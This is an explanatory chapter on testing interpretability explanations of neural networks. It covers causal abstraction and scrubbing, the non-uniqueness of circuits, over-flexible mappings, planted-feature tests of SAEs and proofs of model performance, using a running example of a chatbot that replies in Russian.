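A circuit identifies the parts of a network that matter but may not show what they compute. Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm for that computation by checking whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Suppose members of the chess club can now add "please answer in English" to a message, and the secretary proposes an algorithm with two variables. G is "yes" if the message has at least five moves, and R is "yes" if it contains the request. The model replies in Russian when G is yes and R is no, and in English otherwise. An engineer thinks that one part of the activation, *g*, holds G and another part, *r*, holds R.

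To test this, the engineer runs the model on two messages and copies *g* or *r* from the second run into the first. The algorithm predicts the result.

| First message | Second message | Part copied | Predicted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five moves, no request | Two moves, no request | *g* | English |
| Five moves, no request | Five moves, request | *g* | Russian |
| Five moves, no request | Five moves, request | *r* | English |
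| Two moves, no request | Five moves, request | *g* | Russian |

The second row checks that *g* carries no information about the request. If it did, copying it would switch the reply to English. In the last row, both messages get English replies on their own, but the algorithm predicts Russian for the mixture. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct predictions over many such swaps.

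The engineer also needs a way to find *g* and *r*, which may not be single neurons. Distributed alignment search learns to rotate the activation so that a few coordinates can represent each variable. It adjusts the rotation until swapping those coordinates gives the predicted replies, then tests the rotation on swaps that were not used to learn it.

Causal scrubbing works the other way round. Instead of changing a variable and predicting a new output, it keeps the variables fixed and replaces everything that shouldn't matter. For a message with five moves and no request, the steps are as follows:

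1. Pick another message with at least five moves, perhaps nine moves and a request for English, and copy its *g*.
2. Pick a different message without a request, perhaps a question about parking, and copy its *r*.
3. Fill the parts that should be irrelevant to the language with activations from messages chosen at random.
4. Check whether the reply is still in Russian.

The engineer repeats this for many messages and compares the average result with the untouched model's. Suppose the model really responds to the proportion of English in a message. Step 1 will eventually pick a message with five moves and 300 English words. The reply will then change to English although G is still yes, so the proposed algorithm fails.

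In a real network, *g* may influence the output along several paths, and the hypothesis may be that only one of them matters. Causal scrubbing therefore treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full procedure is often impractical. The result of causal scrubbing is also usually an average, which, like a faithfulness score, can hide errors that cancel.

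### Can several explanations fit one network?

Méloux and colleagues argue that these criteria often can't single out one explanation, because several incompatible circuits and algorithms can meet them in the same network. Researchers accept a circuit if it reproduces the model's behaviour, and an algorithm if it passes the right intervention tests. If only one explanation is correct, meeting these criteria isn't enough to identify it.

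The evidence for the middle step comes from networks small enough for researchers to check every possibility. One had learned XOR, a function of two inputs that returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits that reproduced the function perfectly. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 successful ways to map them onto the network. Larger networks also had more than one explanation that fit.

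These were toy networks trained on very simple functions, so the problem may differ in large models. A language model has to use the same components for many tasks, which might rule out more explanations. But it also has far more components and more redundancy, which could allow more of them. It is unclear how large either effect is, so we can't tell from the toy results alone how bad the problem is in large models.

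Another reply is to set stricter criteria for an explanation, but these don't always single one out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. Two components, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If ablation sets a component to 0, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the model's output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves {A} and {B}, which are the same size and play identical roles.

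Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does help, because the output changes to 1 and the circuit {B} wrongly predicts no change. {A} fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 1. Only {A, B} predicts every result. But in a large model, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, and finding them may take most of the effort.

Pragmatists accept several explanations of one network if each supports prediction and control. But explanations that predict different results for the same intervention can't all be right, and a researcher can check which are wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that, until someone has checked, researchers report every explanation that fits, not just the one the method returned.

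### When the mapping does the work

Sutter and colleagues raise a different problem for causal abstraction. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation to connect the algorithm's variables to the network, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires such a simple mapping. They prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof has five premises:

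- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

The argument depends mainly on the second and third premises. If an activation identifies the whole input, a sufficiently flexible mapping can compute what the algorithm would have computed from that input. If every output is also reachable, the mapping can convert the result of a swap into an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. Because the mapping itself implements the algorithm, the interventions then succeed whether or not the network implements it.

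The experiments suggest that this problem also occurs in real models. Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network and applied it to Pythia models and the John and Mary task. The network reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm closely to small trained models that can't do the task, so the last premise isn't necessary in practice.

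Some of the premises may fail in real models. Computers store activations with limited precision, so two inputs could end up with the same activation, and some outputs may be unreachable. Sutter and colleagues argue that the premises hold well enough, and their experiments support this for the models they studied.

A stronger reply is that the proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible mapping on names that had not appeared in its training, its accuracy was low. A mapping that captured the network's real variable for word order should work as well for Juana and Kristi as for John and Mary. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose at least some false matches.

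Researchers can also use only linear mappings, such as rotations. During the training of one Pythia model, the accuracy of the linear mapping rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes the linear result look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify the preference. There is good evidence that models represent some concepts nonlinearly, which a linear mapping would miss.

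The same uncertainty affects benchmarks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components did substantially better in a competition to locate variables inside language models. These methods may have found variables that linear methods miss, or their mappings may have done more of the computation. Running each method on a random network, and on inputs unlike its training examples, would help distinguish these two explanations.

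### Predictions, baselines and planted causes

An explanation deserves more trust if it predicts something researchers had not yet observed. According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, the model finds the right name by detecting which name appears twice. In the text about the milk, John's name is repeated, so the answer is Mary. The researchers predicted that repeating Mary's name as well would cause the model to make errors, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day."

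The model now preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The result supports the explanation because the two versions differ in exactly the respect that should matter. The test was only partly successful, since some heads also attended to the second "Mary" in a way the original analysis didn't cover. The researchers also concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing about the circuit. An investigator can make such a test as strong as possible by writing down the prediction before running the model, including the size of the effect and the cases where nothing should change.

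A complicated explanation should also do better than a simple one. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) found in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables, and that distributed alignment search did best. Karvonen and colleagues' comparison with a plain reading of the transcript follows the same principle. If a simple method predicts the behaviour equally well, there must be some other reason to use the complicated one.

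An examiner can plant a known cause and check whether the explanation identifies it. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations by adding together small selections from 3,200 known directions. They set the SAEs to the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

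The SAEs found the common features but missed nearly all of the rare ones. This is a serious weakness when investigating a strange output, which may well depend on a rarely active feature. SAEs may do better on real models, though, because the features there probably have more structure than random directions do. Tests that use planted behaviours may instead be too easy, because the planting can leave traces that help reveal the cause, as the auditing games showed.

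A repair can also confirm an explanation if it works for the stated reason. Suppose the chess club's supplier blames a Russian chess magazine in the training data, retrains the model without it, and finds that the replies are now in English. Retraining changes many things, so this result alone is not decisive. If the magazine taught the model to associate moves with Russian, each move should now add almost nothing to the Russian logit, instead of 0.5. Messages written in Russian should still get Russian replies, and removing an equally large set of unrelated documents should not fix the problem. Thinking Machines' repair of nondeterminism was similarly convincing because the new software changed little besides the order of the additions.

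### Proofs from mechanisms

The most demanding test is to turn an explanation into a proof about the model's performance. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) does this for small transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

A computer can prove how accurate such a model is without an explanation, by trying every list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million. But suppose the model works by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that gets the most attention. A program could then check the attention for only 64², or 4,096, pairs of numbers, check the copying separately, and combine the results into a guarantee such as "the model is right on at least 90% of lists".

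Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form, which other researchers have since taken up. A verifying program takes the model's weights and the explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on the model's accuracy. The bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because the program checks the weights. A wrong or vague explanation only makes the bound weaker or the computation longer. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so the tightness of the bound can measure faithfulness without anyone having to choose an ablation.

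The main obstacle is what they call structureless errors. Every explanation leaves small remainders in the weights that follow no pattern anyone can describe. A proof has to assume the worst about them. If there are 100 remainders and each can shift a logit by 0.1 in either direction, the worst case is a shift of 10. If their signs are independent, the typical shift is only

0.1 × √100 = 1

In a deep network these worst cases compound from layer to layer until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing strict proofs with estimates of the typical case, which is close to what the Alignment Research Center hopes to get from its heuristic estimators. The proofs by Gross and colleagues so far cover only one-layer models without MLPs on a toy task, and they gave no new insight into how the models work.

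### A checklist for a finished explanation

No investigation can apply all of these tests, and how many are enough depends on what the explanation is for. A written record makes the gaps visible. It should cover five things:

1. The question. State which output needs explaining, and in contrast to what. For the chess club, this might be why the model replies in Russian rather than English to an English question with five moves, when it replies in English to the same question with four.

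2. The inputs covered. Give the model version, the settings and the kinds of prompt, and how often the behaviour occurs on them. Say which prompts suggested the explanation and which tested it. An account based on short messages about chess shouldn't claim to cover long messages or other games.

3. Each causal link, with the test behind it. One link might run from the magazine to the learned association, another from the moves to a representation of an annotated game, and a third from there to the Russian logit. For each, say whether someone changed the cause and measured the effect, observed a correlation, or only found the link plausible. Report how many components and analyses were tried. Hu and colleagues would add a description of what each part does, specific enough to predict which quantities an intervention should leave alone.

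4. The rivals excluded. Name the other explanations and the result that counts against each one, such as the reply to a message with five moves and 300 English words. Include the random control and the simplest method that might have done as well.

5. What remains unexplained. List the prompts where the explanation fails, the share of the effect it doesn't account for, and any rival that fits equally well. If the formula for *d* is right for 95 messages out of 100, the other five belong in the record, because they may have a different cause.
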